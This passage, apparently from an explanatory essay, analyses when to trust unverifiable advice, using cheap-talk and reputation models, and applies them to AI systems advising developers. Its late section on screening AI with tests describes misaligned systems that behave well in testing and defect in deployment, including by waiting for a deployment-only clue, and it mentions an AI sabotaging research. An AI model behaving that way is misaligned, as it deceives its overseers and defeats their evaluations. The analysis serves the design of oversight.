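The running case has the same two doubts, about whether the speaker is aligned (*c*) and whether its evidence is right (*q*). This example uses *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, with 1,000 proposals, of which 300 are good and 700 are bad.

- Aligned speakers report on 240 of the good proposals and 560 of the bad ones. They say "accept" to 216 of the good and 56 of the bad, and "reject" to the rest.
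- Misaligned speakers report on 60 good proposals and 140 bad ones, and say "accept" to all of them.

The principal hears "accept" 472 times, and the proposal is good in 276 of those cases. When she hears "accept", the probability that the proposal is good is therefore 276/472, or about 0.58, which is just high enough for her to accept. If only half of the speakers are aligned, the probability falls to 285/670, or about 0.43, and she rejects.

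In general, a good proposal leads to "accept" with probability 1 − *c* + *cq*, because a misaligned speaker always says it and an aligned one says it when its evidence is right. A bad proposal leads to "accept" with probability 1 − *cq*, since she hears "reject" only from an aligned speaker whose evidence is right. Her posterior exceeds one half when

*p*(1 − *c* + *cq*) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *cq*)

The terms containing all three letters cancel, which leaves

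*c* > (1 − 2*p*) / (*q* − *p*)

The numerator measures how strongly she leans towards rejection, and the denominator measures how far the quality of the evidence exceeds her prior. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Proof (*q* = 1) would lower it only to 0.57. The threshold rises to 0.8 at *q* = 0.8 and to 1 at *q* = 0.7. At *q* = 0.7, "accept" cannot persuade her, because even a speaker certain to be aligned would raise her probability only to one half, and any doubt about motives would leave it lower.

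If *q* is 0.7 or less, the principal should reject whether or not the speaker is aligned. This is one reason to settle how good the evidence could be before worrying about the speaker's honesty.

A speaker who knows when he is ignorant is more useful than *q* alone suggests. Suppose the speaker knows the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise has only a coin toss. If he reported the answer or the toss, he would be right 70% of the time, so *q* would be 0.7 and he could not persuade the principal. But if he can tell when he knows the answer, as the speaker in Lupia and McCubbins's model can, an aligned speaker with only a coin toss will say "reject", the better choice on the prior. Every "accept" from an aligned speaker is then correct. The condition becomes 0.3(1 − 0.6*c*) > 0.7(1 − *c*), and the threshold for *c* falls from 1 to about 0.77. The principal should therefore ask both how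 often the speaker is right and whether he would have kept quiet, or said no, if he had found nothing.

The formula also shows what a wrong estimate costs. Let accepting a good proposal be worth 1 and accepting a bad one −1. A principal who accepts whenever she hears "accept" gains on average

*c*(*q* − *p*) − (1 − 2*p*)

per proposal, while rejecting everything gains her nothing. If *c* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, as she believes, following the advice is worth 0.08, compared with 0.20 if every speaker were aligned. If only half of the speakers are in fact aligned, she loses an average of 0.10. If 80% are aligned but their evidence is right only 70% of the time, she loses 0.08. The report is equally persuasive in all of these cases because her estimates are the same. Her margin was small even when they were correct, so an overestimate of *c* by 0.14 is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

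### Statements against interest

The 1,000 proposals also produce 528 reports of "reject", and only 24 of those proposals are good. That puts the posterior at about 0.05. If only half of the speakers are aligned, she hears "reject" less often, but the posterior is the same. In fact it does not depend on *c* at all, provided that *c* is above zero, because misaligned speakers never say "reject". The word can come only from an aligned speaker, so she can weigh it by the quality of the evidence alone:

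*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*) = 0.03/0.66 ≈ 0.05

A report is a *statement against interest* if believing it would lead the principal to a decision she suspects the speaker does not want. If a surgeon who earns his living by operating advises a patient against an operation, she does not need to worry that his fee biased his advice, but he may still have misread the scans.

In the running case, this clear message changes nothing, because the principal would have rejected the proposal anyway. An adviser known to prefer "yes" is most useful to someone who already intends to say yes. Suppose the principal's prior is 0.6 instead of 0.3. She would accept without advice, and hearing "accept" would not change her decision. But "reject" would lower her posterior to about 0.14 and lead her to reject the proposal, however much she distrusts the speaker. With accepting still worth 1 or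 −1, consulting the speaker gains her 0.3*c* on average, or 0.06 even if only one speaker in five is aligned.

The argument depends on misaligned speakers never saying "reject". Suppose instead that they say it one time in ten, at random, to look honest. With *p* = 0.3, her posterior after "reject" is still about 0.05 at *c* = 0.8, but it rises to 0.08 at *c* = 0.5 and 0.19 at *c* = 0.1. A little pretence therefore does little harm if most speakers are aligned, but it makes the message much less useful if few are.

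The argument also depends on what the speaker wants, which differs between the running case and Lupia and McCubbins's *The Democratic Dilemma*. In the book, the speaker with conflicting interests is an opponent who wants the principal to make the wrong choice, whatever it is. He says "worse" about a good proposal as readily as "better" about a bad one, so neither word is against his interest. The table compares his effect with that of the speaker who always says "accept", when *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.9 and the opponent says the opposite of what his evidence shows.

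| Chance *c* that the speaker is aligned | After "accept", if others always say "accept" | After "accept", if others are opponents | After "reject", if others always say "accept" | After "reject", if others are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The threshold for acting on "accept" rises from two thirds to three quarters if the misaligned speakers are opponents. The columns for "reject" differ more. At *c* = 0.5, the principal learns nothing from a possible opponent's "reject", but a possible enthusiast's "reject" is close to decisive.

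Negotiators and rival firms may be opponents who gain from the principal's mistakes, but salesmen and surgeons rarely are, because they gain from the purchase or operation whether or not it is a mistake. If an AI system were trying to make its developer's research fail, it would recommend flawed methods and advise against sound ones, so its warnings would deserve no more trust than its approvals. The principal should be fairly sure what a speaker's interest is before giving him extra weight for arguing against it.

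She may also learn from an opponent by listening when he is talking to someone else. According to the student notes in Wikisum, the book's example is a Democrat who listens to the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh addressing Republicans. Limbaugh shares interests with his audience, so he has a reason to inform them, and the Democrat can use the information to draw her own conclusions. She couldn't do this if he were speaking to her, because he would adapt what he said. The method stops working once so many Democrats listen that he takes them into account.

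### How the threshold moves with the stakes

So far, accepting a bad proposal has cost as much as accepting a good one gains. Often it costs more. A developer who adopts a flawed training method may have to discard months of work, while a sound one may only make her next system slightly cheaper to train. Let *L* be the loss from accepting a bad proposal, measured in units of the gain from accepting a good one. She should then accept only if her posterior exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), and "accept" persuades her only if

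*c* > ((1 − *p*)*L* − *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*qL* − *p*(1 − *q*))

At *L* = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. With *p* = 0.3 it gives the following thresholds.

| Loss *L* from a bad proposal | Posterior needed | Threshold for *c* if *q* = 0.9 | Threshold for *c* if *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
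| 4 | 0.80 | cannot persuade | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.91 | cannot persuade | 0.96 |

If a mistake loses half as much as a success gains, a speaker who is probably misaligned can still persuade the principal, because the proposal was nearly worth accepting on the prior alone and a small rise in her confidence is enough. If a mistake loses twice as much as a success gains, the speaker must be about 90% likely to be aligned to persuade her. If it loses more than about 3.9 times as much, even a speaker certain to be aligned cannot persuade her with evidence that is right 90% of the time, because that evidence cannot raise her posterior above 0.79.

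Better evidence removes that ceiling but not the doubt about motives. Even when the evidence is proof, the highest chance of misalignment the principal can tolerate is *p*/((1 − *p*)*L*), which here is 0.43/*L*, so doubling the loss halves it. For a loss of 100, she could act on "accept" only if fewer than about one speaker in 230 were misaligned. Nobody is likely to estimate *c* that precisely for a surgeon or an AI system, so an unverifiable "accept" should not be enough when a mistake would cause a very large loss.

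The same speaker may therefore be believable on one question and not on another, even if he is equally honest and competent on both. A patient can reasonably take her surgeon's word about a minor procedure and still insist on a second opinion before an operation that could cripple her.

### The coin tosses

In Lupia and McCubbins's coin-toss experiments, advisers told the truth much more often when the listener's correct predictions earned them money than when her mistakes did. Listeners were also significantly more likely to follow an adviser who they thought shared their interests. According to Wikisum's notes, the experiments supported all the hypotheses in their book, at least in that setting.

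Boudreau, McCubbins and Coulson (2008), in *Knowing when to trust others*, repeated the game with 47 adults from the University of California, Davis. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. They knew that a "reporter" in another room saw each toss and could lie about it. In some rounds the reporter also earned 50 cents when the participant was right, and in others when the participant was wrong. Each participant made 20 predictions under each arrangement and got no feedback until the end, so the reporter could not build a reputation.

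Participants' predictions matched the report 92% of the time when they and the reporter shared interests, and 58% of the time when their interests conflicted. Participants also took longer to respond when interests conflicted. When the researchers kept the conflict but told participants that the reporter lost a dollar for each lie, predictions matched the report 93% of the time.

A computer sent the reporter's messages, which were modelled on those of the advisers in the 1998 experiments, and no participant expressed suspicion afterwards. The 2008 experiment is therefore evidence only about listeners. It shows that people who understand a speaker's payoffs take them into account, even when they have never met him and know nothing about his character.

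A listener who ignores the report should match it half the time by chance. Participants matched it 58% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference, so some of them gave slight credit to a speaker who they knew would profit from their errors. Cai and Wang's receivers also believed too much, and it cost them more.

The game is an easy test of the theory. A coin toss sets the listener's prior at one half and she loses the same amount by either mistake, so she should follow any advice that is better than chance. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, an even prior puts the threshold at *c* = 1/2 for any *k* above zero. The 2008 participants also knew the reporter's interests for certain. Their behaviour doesn't show whether people demand more from a speaker when they already lean against the advice or have more to lose, as the principal must in the running case.

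### Two talk-show hosts and an insurance industry

For a test outside the laboratory, Lupia and McCubbins asked 1,464 people by telephone whether spending money to build prisons was a good idea. They randomly divided the respondents into five equal groups. Interviewers told four of the groups that a talk-show host, either Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending, and mentioned no host to the fifth. They also asked how much the host knew about the consequences of building prisons, and how often the respondent agreed with him on political issues.

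As the theory predicts, respondents were more likely to share the host's reported view if they thought that he was knowledgeable and that they usually agreed with him. Joseph adds that some respondents who disagreed with the host but considered him knowledgeable became more likely to oppose the spending when they heard that he supported it.

In the model, a listener who faces a likely opponent should ignore his advice rather than do the opposite, because an opponent who expected this would change his message. The respondents were more like the Democrat watching Limbaugh. They heard his opinion second-hand, he had not chosen it with them in mind, and they could reasonably infer that they would dislike a policy he liked.

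The researchers assigned hosts and positions at random, but they could not assign respondents' opinions of the hosts. People who regard Limbaugh as a knowledgeable ally differ from other people in many ways, some of which may affect how they respond to his opinions on prisons. The survey also has no right answer to compare with the responses, so it can show who persuaded whom but not whether anyone was enlightened.

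Lupia's earlier study of insurance reform in California comes closer to measuring enlightenment. Voters faced five competing initiatives after campaigns that had cost more than $80 million. Lupia used an exit poll to compare three groups: well-informed voters, poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position, and poorly informed voters who did not. According to Joseph, voters who knew whether the industry had endorsed an initiative were more likely to vote in line with their own economic objectives. The industry did not share every voter's interests, but its own were well known, and it had to campaign publicly for what it wanted. Voters were not randomly assigned knowledge of the endorsement, however, and those who had it may have been more attentive in general.

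### Do people judge by interests and knowledge at all?

One objection to the model is that listeners seldom reason this way. They believe people they like, people from their own party, or people who speak fluently and look like experts. Boudreau (2007) starts *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* from the well-established finding that citizens rely on party labels, polls and candidates' appearance. Lupia and McCubbins themselves list many such cues from earlier research, including likeability and elite status. The question is difficult partly because two disciplines have studied it separately. *Who Can Persuade Whom?* (2009) remarks that political psychologists and rational choice theorists have little to do with each other, although explaining political behaviour is a core concern of both.

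Lupia and McCubbins reply that reputation, party and ideology are "useful heuristics only if they convey information about knowledge and trust". People use a party label because it tells them something about what a speaker wants. If they learned that a particular member of their party wanted the opposite of what they want, the label would no longer help them. The book takes an example from Samuel Popkin's work on voters, in which President Gerald Ford showed in public that he did not know how to eat a tamale. According to the notes in Wikisum, this hurt Ford only among voters who knew how to eat one and who took his ignorance of Latino culture as a sign that he was also ignorant of Latino concerns. Other voters drew no conclusion about his knowledge.

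The survey offers some support for this reply. Lupia compared respondents who shared the host's ideology with those who did not, and concluded that ideology worked through perceived agreement and knowledge, not the other way round. As with the survey's other results, this evidence is limited because respondents reported all of these perceptions themselves.

Bayes' rule shows when a cue deserves attention. Suppose the principal in the running case starts with *c* = 0.6. With *q* = 0.9, "accept" brings her posterior only to 0.47, and she rejects. She then notices that the speaker has a warm, candid manner. If she believes that 80% of aligned speakers have this manner and only 40% of misaligned ones do, she should raise *c* to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16), or 0.75. This puts *c* above the threshold and raises her posterior to 0.55, so she accepts. But if misaligned speakers are in fact just as likely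 to have this manner, *c* is still 0.6, and she loses an average of 0.04 each time she relies on such a speaker.

A manner that anyone can easily adopt is likely to lose its value as evidence, as cheap talk does. If warmth persuades people, misaligned speakers have good reason to be warm, and warmth will no longer distinguish them from aligned ones. Fluency is likewise a poor sign of knowledge if an ignorant speaker can be as fluent as an expert. Party membership or a long record of public positions is harder to fake for a single conversation.

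The reply explains why cues persuade, but it does not answer the worry behind the objection that people choose bad cues. A listener who trusts a pleasant voice fits the model as someone with a high *c*, and she may still be wrong. Lupia looks to institutions to help correct such mistakes.

In Boudreau's experiments, undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego solved mathematics problems for money, as a stand-in for political choices, and received statements from an endorser. The statements consistently improved the decisions of both the more and the less able students only when the endorser's incentives were clear. Boudreau concludes that cues can substitute for knowledge but are much more fragile than earlier research had suggested. This gives a principal reason to find out how an expert is paid before considering how he comes across.

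Lupia and McCubbins returned to the subject two decades later in *Democracy's Continuing Dilemma* (2019), an article in a symposium on their book. As its subtitle indicates, the article addresses how to build credibility in chaotic times. This is a problem for speakers as well as listeners, because an honest expert gains nothing from his honesty if his listeners cannot perceive it.

Joseph accepts most of the theory but doubts that it applies as widely as hoped. The theory assumes that the principal's interests are settled. If she has no firm view of what she wants, or would change her mind after discussing it with others, it is unclear what it would mean for a speaker to share her interests. Joseph also objects that many decisions are not choices between two options. In *Anderson v. W.R. Grace & Co.*, a lawsuit over contaminated drinking water, the jurors had to decide whether particular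 chemicals had reached two wells and, if so, when the contamination began. Deciding which side to trust could not give them those dates. The jurors said they could not determine many of them, and they answered one question with a date chosen at random.

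## Judge the speaker's expertise and track record

The principal can look to the speaker's past reports to estimate *c* (whether the speaker is aligned) and *q* (whether its evidence is right). She could not check those reports when she heard them either, but later events may have shown whether some were right, for instance when a training method she adopted failed in use.

### What past accuracy shows

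Suppose the principal puts *c* at 0.8 and thinks the speaker's evidence is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 60% of the time. Her average estimate of *q* is 0.75, which would require *c* to exceed 0.89, so she rejects. She then looks up ten earlier reports on matters where the speaker had nothing to gain by lying, and finds all ten correct. A speaker who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and one who is right 60% of the time would do so with probability 0.006. She should now be 98% sure that the speaker is the better-informed type. Her estimate of *q* rises to 0.89, the threshold for *c* falls to 0.67, and she accepts.

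Her estimate of *c* is still 0.8. A misaligned speaker would also have told the truth on those ten matters, so the record doesn't help her tell which type of speaker she has. Past accuracy is evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned speaker would have reported differently.

A perfect record can even count against a speaker if a misaligned speaker would have produced the same one. Suppose his ten earlier reports were all "accept", on proposals like the present one, and all ten proposals turned out to be good. A misaligned speaker was certain to say "accept" every time. An aligned speaker with *q* = 0.9 had only a 35% chance of doing so, because his evidence would usually have been wrong at least once. The principal should therefore lower *c* from 0.8 to 0.58, which is below the threshold. She would have learned much more from a single "reject", since misaligned speakers in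 the running case never say it.

Principals often see only the less useful kind of record. If the principal rejects a proposal, nobody tries it, so she does not learn whether the speaker was right. The reports she can score are therefore mostly "accept". Each one lowers *c*, slightly if the proposal succeeded and sharply if it failed. One failure would lower *c* from 0.8 to 0.29.

A track record may also understate what a speaker knows. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who delays using secret information so that he seems ignorant and his target acts more openly. A speaker who expects to gain from being underrated has the same reason to do badly on early questions.

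When judging a speaker's track record, the principal should count only the reports that she has since learned were true or false. How often he has convinced people is a different record, since he can convince them without being right.

### Trust built up to be spent

A speaker who knows that the principal keeps a record will take that into account. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a party who must decide whether to trust another whose motives she does not know. The other party becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, and also describes when the trusted party gains by exploiting his reputation.

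A two-period example illustrates the condition. In each period the principal chooses between two options that look equally good to her, and the speaker knows which is right. She gains 1 if she chooses correctly in the first period and loses 1 if she doesn't; in the second period she gains or loses *S*. The speaker is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. She believes there is a 0.8 probability that the speaker is a friend, and she learns whether her first choice was right before making the second.

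The second period is the last, so an enemy no longer needs to keep her trust. He lies, and gains *S* if she still believes him. In the first period he loses 1 by telling the truth but keeps her trust, for a total of *S* − 1. If he lies instead, he gains 1 but is exposed, and she ignores him afterward. He therefore tells the truth first if *S* − 1 is greater than 1, which means *S* is greater than 2. In general, an enemy stops telling the truth once lying rather than telling the truth gains him more now than he can still expect to gain from being believed later.

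If *S* is 5, friends and enemies both report truthfully in the first period, so the principal enters the second with *c* still at 0.8. She should follow the advice, because it is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 to her on average, but the truthful first report has not reduced her risk of being deceived. If *S* is 1.5, an enemy lies at once, so a truthful first report proves that the speaker is a friend. Before she trusts a speaker more because of a truthful report, she should therefore ask whether an enemy would also have told the truth in order to gain more by lying later.

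Longer records offer some protection. Suppose ten matters worth 1 each come before the large one. An enemy who tells the truth about all ten loses 10, and he could have gained 1 by lying about the first, so he does better by waiting only if *S*, the value of the large matter, is above 11. This protection exists only because he loses something with each truthful report. If he had no stake in the ten small matters, he would lose nothing by being honest about them and would wait for a large matter of any size.

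An enemy may sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie. If the principal's probability *c* that the speaker is a friend is only 0.3, and *S* is 5, there is an equilibrium in which an enemy tells the truth in the first period with probability 3/7. She then hears the truth 60% of the time, so the advice is worth following on the small matter even though the speaker is probably an enemy. A truthful report raises *c* to 0.5, and she then follows the advice on the large matter 40% of the time.

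All of this assumes that she discovers any lie. If she discovers it only with probability *d*, an enemy she trusts lies in the first period whenever *dS* is below 2. With *S* = 5, he lies if her chance of finding out is below 40%. When reports are hard to verify even afterwards, a clean record may mean only that nobody caught the lies.

### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Sobel assumed that a well-meaning speaker always tells the truth. Morris (2001) drops that assumption in *Political Correctness* and finds that concern for reputation can make an honest adviser lie. His example is a social scientist who is not racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken, even though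 she and the policy maker want the same things.

In Morris's model, a decision-maker consults an adviser twice. Each time, the truth is equally likely to favour "yes" or "no", and the adviser has evidence that is right with a known probability. The decision-maker sets a policy between 0 and 1, equal to the probability he gives to "yes", and then learns the truth. A good adviser shares his aims, while a biased one always wants the policy as high as possible. In any equilibrium where first-period advice is informative, biased advisers say "yes" more often than good ones. Saying "yes" therefore always lowers the adviser's reputation, even if it turns out to be correct, and saying "no" always raises it.

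A good adviser cares about this because she wants her later advice to count. Suppose the evidence is right 90% of the time, *c* is 0.8, and the decision-maker expects good advisers to be candid and biased ones always to say "yes". If she says "no", he becomes certain that she is good, and her next "yes" will move the policy to 0.90. If she says "yes" and is proved right, he lowers *c* to 0.78, and her next "yes" will move the policy only to 0.76. If she says "yes" and is proved wrong, he lowers *c* to 0.29, and her next "yes" will move the policy only to 0.57.

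With those numbers, Morris's equations imply that a good adviser with evidence for "yes" will say "no" if the later decision matters more than about 42 times as much as the present one. If *c* starts at 0.5, the threshold is about 14 times. A good adviser is therefore likely to be candid when she has only one more decision of similar importance ahead of her, but less likely when she expects to advise for years or when the suspicion itself would harm her.

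Morris proves that no information passes in the first period once good advisers care enough about their reputations. To distinguish themselves from biased advisers, they say "no" so often that a "yes" does more damage to the reputation of anyone who says it. Biased advisers then have less reason to say "yes", since it also persuades nobody, and both kinds of adviser end up giving the same answers.

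The case for relying on statements against interest is weaker when speakers may make them to avoid looking biased. A surgeon who knows that his patients suspect him of operating for money, for example, may send home someone who needs surgery. If aligned speakers in the running case say "reject" half the time when their evidence is favourable, the posterior after "reject" is 0.20 instead of 0.05.

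Morris still sees value in reputation, because keeping a record also makes biased advisers more careful and helps the principal learn what kind of adviser she has. Which of these effects is largest depends on the numbers, and in some cases the principal would do better if she could promise in advance not to hold an adviser's advice against him later.

### Experts who want to look able

An expert with no stake in the decision and no fear of seeming biased may still slant his report to appear good at his job. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose only aim is a reputation for accurate information. An evaluator hears his forecast, later sees what happened, and revises her opinion of his ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that even with this check, he cannot reveal everything he knows in equilibrium, except in specially balanced cases.

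Their simplest example has two possible outcomes and an expert who does not know his own ability. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium only if the expert's average accuracy, *q*, is at least as high as the prior probability of the likelier outcome. In the running case a proposal is bad with probability 0.7, so *q* must be at least 0.7. If *q* is only 0.6 and the evidence points to "good", the expert puts the probability that the proposal is good at 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. He therefore forecasts "bad", because that is still more likely to be proved right.

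If accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, the expert's misreport doesn't hurt the principal, because she would reject the proposal at 0.39 anyway. But if a bad proposal would harm her only half as much as a good one would benefit her, she should accept anything above 0.33. An honest report would then have led her to accept, and she misses a worthwhile proposal because the expert wanted to look accurate.

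In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples where evidence comes in degrees, experts shade their forecasts towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme forecast is more likely to look poorly informed. They can then convey only part of what they know, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, although these experts do not care what the principal decides. Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate instead. They have an incentive to do so if the evaluator takes their forecasts as their full opinion, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

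Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the two-outcome version on 94 participants at Bocconi University. A computer drew a ball from one of two urns. Each ball had a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other the two colours were unrelated. The reporter saw the shell, but not which urn the ball came from, and sent the evaluator a report of the shell's colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned. To simplify the task, the rules let reporters misreport only an orange shell.

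Shells matched cores 75% of the time on average, so honest reporting could be an equilibrium when 6 of the 10 cores were blue, but not when 8 were. Among experienced reporters, 49% of plans were truthful in the first case and 37% in the second. This difference is modest but in the predicted direction. Misreporting was slightly more common than honesty even when honesty could be an equilibrium. Many reporters revealed less than the theory predicts, whereas people revealed more than predicted in Cai and Wang's experiment, where speakers cared about the listener's decision.

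About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both cases. Another 30% were mostly truthful in both, and the theory cannot explain their truthfulness when 8 cores are blue. Only 15% made the switch the theory predicts, from mostly truthful to mostly untruthful.

Evaluators ranked the possible combinations of report and core correctly, but did not work out when reporters were more likely to lie. They treated an inaccurate report as a sign of bad information, though it was often a strategic lie. In the 8-blue case, after a report of "blue" and an orange core, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average. Someone who knew how reporters behaved would have said 44%, because many of those reports were lies about an orange shell and revealed little about which urn the reporter had.

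In further sessions, Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computers. When the computers were programmed to believe every report, truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points in the 6-blue case and did not change significantly in the 8-blue case. When the computers learned from experience how far to trust reporters, the reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators. An expert's honesty therefore depended partly on whether he expected the evaluator to believe him. If the principal already leans strongly one way, an expert concerned about his reputation is likely to agree with her, so his agreement should add little to her confidence. This is one reason to ask experts mainly about matters that are truly uncertain.

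### Getting an expert to say "I don't know"

In the running case, a speaker who kept quiet when he had no evidence was far more useful than one who guessed. But experts have reasons to guess. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) quotes a story in which interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey told Daryl Morey that he was not certain enough in his opinions. He said he wasn't certain, and they replied that clients paid too much for him not to be sure.

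In Backus and Little's model, a question may or may not be answerable. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it isn't. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. Both want the principal to think they are competent. For example, an expert might be competent with probability 0.5, and the question might be answerable with probability 0.3 and have two possible answers, the likelier of which has probability 0.6.

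Suppose first that the principal later learns the right answer, and that she expects experts to admit ignorance. An expert who says "I don't know" is either incompetent or competent but facing an unanswerable question, so she puts the probability that he is competent at 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. If he guesses the likelier answer instead, he has a 60% chance of being right, which would convince her that he is competent. If he is wrong, she learns that he did not know, just as she would have if he had admitted it, so her estimate falls no lower than 0.41. Guessing therefore raises her expected estimate of his competence to at least 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.76, so he guesses. Backus and Little show that an expert who cares only about his reputation never admits ignorance under this kind of check, whatever the probabilities.

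Now suppose that she also finds out whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who faces an unanswerable question admits that he doesn't know, because a guess would expose him. If he admits it, she will see that nobody could have known, and her estimate will stay at 0.5. An incompetent expert can't tell whether the question is answerable. If he admits ignorance, he is exposed when the question was answerable and keeps his 0.5 when it was not, which gives him 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average. A guess helps him only if the question was answerable and he is right, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so he admits ignorance too.

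Write *a* for the probability that the question is answerable, *g* for the probability that the expert is competent and *w* for the probability of the likelier answer. Every expert will be honest when both checks are available if

*a* ≤ *g* / (*g* + *w*)

In the example this limit is 0.45. If the principal can check only whether the question was answerable, honesty is still possible if the expert cares at least slightly about the decision and *a* is no greater than *g*/(1 + *g*), which is 0.33 in the example. An expert with no interest in the decision would have no reason to reveal a known answer. The method therefore works best for hard questions and well-regarded experts. When most questions are answerable, incompetent experts will sometimes guess, but competent ones will still admit ignorance if both checks are in place.

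The claim that checking answers *never* works assumes that the principal cannot treat a wrong guess as special evidence of incompetence. Backus and Little make this assumption because competent and incompetent experts who do not know the answer face the same incentives. If the principal could draw that inference, an answer check alone would sometimes make honesty possible. They consider the threat of being judged this way fragile, because nothing in the experts' situations explains why incompetent ones would guess more often. An expert who cared enough about the decision, or faced a penalty for error, would also have more reason to be honest.

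Checking whether a question was answerable is often easier than checking the answer. Backus and Little suggest peer review, in which other experts judge whether a study could have succeeded, without having to repeat it. They also argue that firms should have experts manage experts when the questions are hard. If an AI system tests a training method for a week and reports no serious flaw, its developer could ask a second team whether those tests could have revealed one. If they could not, the useful answer would have been "I don't know", and a confident report of no serious flaw counts against the system even if the method later works.

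### Tests that an AI system cannot tell from real tasks

Enemies in the two-period example behaved well on small matters because they knew the large one was still to come. A speaker who could not tell which decision was important would have to treat them all alike. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) applies this idea to AI systems, which a developer can copy, reset and run many times on simulated tasks.

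In their model, a principal must decide whether to deploy a system that is either aligned or misaligned. On each task, the system can take a good action or a bad one. She first runs *N* tests, in which the system's actions have no real consequences. If the system can recognise tests, it takes the good action in all of them and whichever action it prefers once deployed, so the tests are useless. But if she erases its memory between tasks and makes tests look exactly like real work, it has to choose a single probability *x* of taking the good action for both tests and deployment.

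Suppose she deploys it only if it passes every test. Once deployed, a misaligned system gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, and it gets nothing if she does not deploy it. If it always behaves badly she will never deploy it, and if it always behaves well deployment gives it only a loss. On average it gets

*x*ᴺ × (*R* − (*R* + 1)*x*)

which is greatest when *x* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). However many tests there are, *x* stays below *R*/(*R* + 1), so enough tests will almost certainly catch it. The table gives its chance of passing, and the principal's estimate of *c* after the system has passed every test, if she started at 0.8 and aligned systems always pass.

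| Tests | Chance that a misaligned system passes all, *R* = 1 | Chance that a misaligned system passes all, *R* = 9 | *c* afterwards, *R* = 1 | *c* afterwards, *R* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 5% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% | above 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50 | close to 0 | 0.2% | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Ten truthful reports on matters where both types tell the truth left *c* at 0.8. Ten tests of this kind raise it to at least 0.97 in both columns, because a misaligned system would probably have behaved differently in them. The system with more to gain from deployment is harder to catch, since it is willing to behave well more often in order to be deployed.

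The same uncertainty restrains misaligned systems that pass, because they cannot tell when they have been deployed. If *R* is large and the principal values the good action highly enough, a misaligned system may behave well so often that she gains by deploying it. Screening does not require her to commit to a rule in advance, but Chen and colleagues show that she must be able to do so to benefit fully from this good behavior. Otherwise she would be tempted to deploy any system worth deploying, and the system, expecting this, would have less reason to behave well.

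The principal could instead leave the system's memory intact and choose the number of tests at random, so that the system cannot tell whether a task is a test. This works as well as erasing its memory if she can commit to the plan. Otherwise it fails, because at the last possible task the system knows that it has been deployed and will take the bad action. The principal knows this too, so she will not deploy the system unless she was already willing to deploy it untested.

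The assumption that a system cannot distinguish a test from real work is a strong one. Chen and colleagues relax it by letting the system see clues about whether it is being tested or deployed. Screening still works with enough tests, provided that no clue appears only in deployment. If one did, such as a kind of request that developers never simulate, a misaligned system could behave well until it saw that clue and so pass any number of tests.

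Their model also needs tasks that the principal can simulate well, that have real consequences only in deployment, and that she can evaluate in testing. They say a proof of an important mathematical conjecture is easy to evaluate, but doubt that valuable long-term planning is. Unverifiable reports fail the evaluation condition by definition. A developer can partly get around this by mixing questions about training methods whose flaws she already knows with questions about methods whose flaws she doesn't. But the known cases must look like the open ones to a system that may know the subject better than she does, and their flaws must be as hard to find.

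Deploying only after a perfect score also assumes that an aligned system never fails a test. In the running case, aligned speakers have misleading evidence one time in ten, so a principal who required a perfect score on ten tests would reject about 65% of them. If she allows some errors, she needs more tests to tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

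## Add checks, penalties and costs of speaking

A principal who cannot settle her doubts about a speaker's motives may be able to change his incentives instead. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a chance of verification, a penalty for lying or a visible cost of speaking can each replace common interests as a reason to believe the speaker. Many reports are unverifiable only because checking every one would take too many resources, and the principal may still be able to check a few.

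### How often to check

In the running case, suppose *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.9, and the misaligned speaker gains 1 whenever the principal accepts. Before acting, she investigates a randomly chosen share *v* of "accept" reports and learns whether each of those proposals is good. If one is bad, she rejects it and imposes a penalty of 4 on the speaker.

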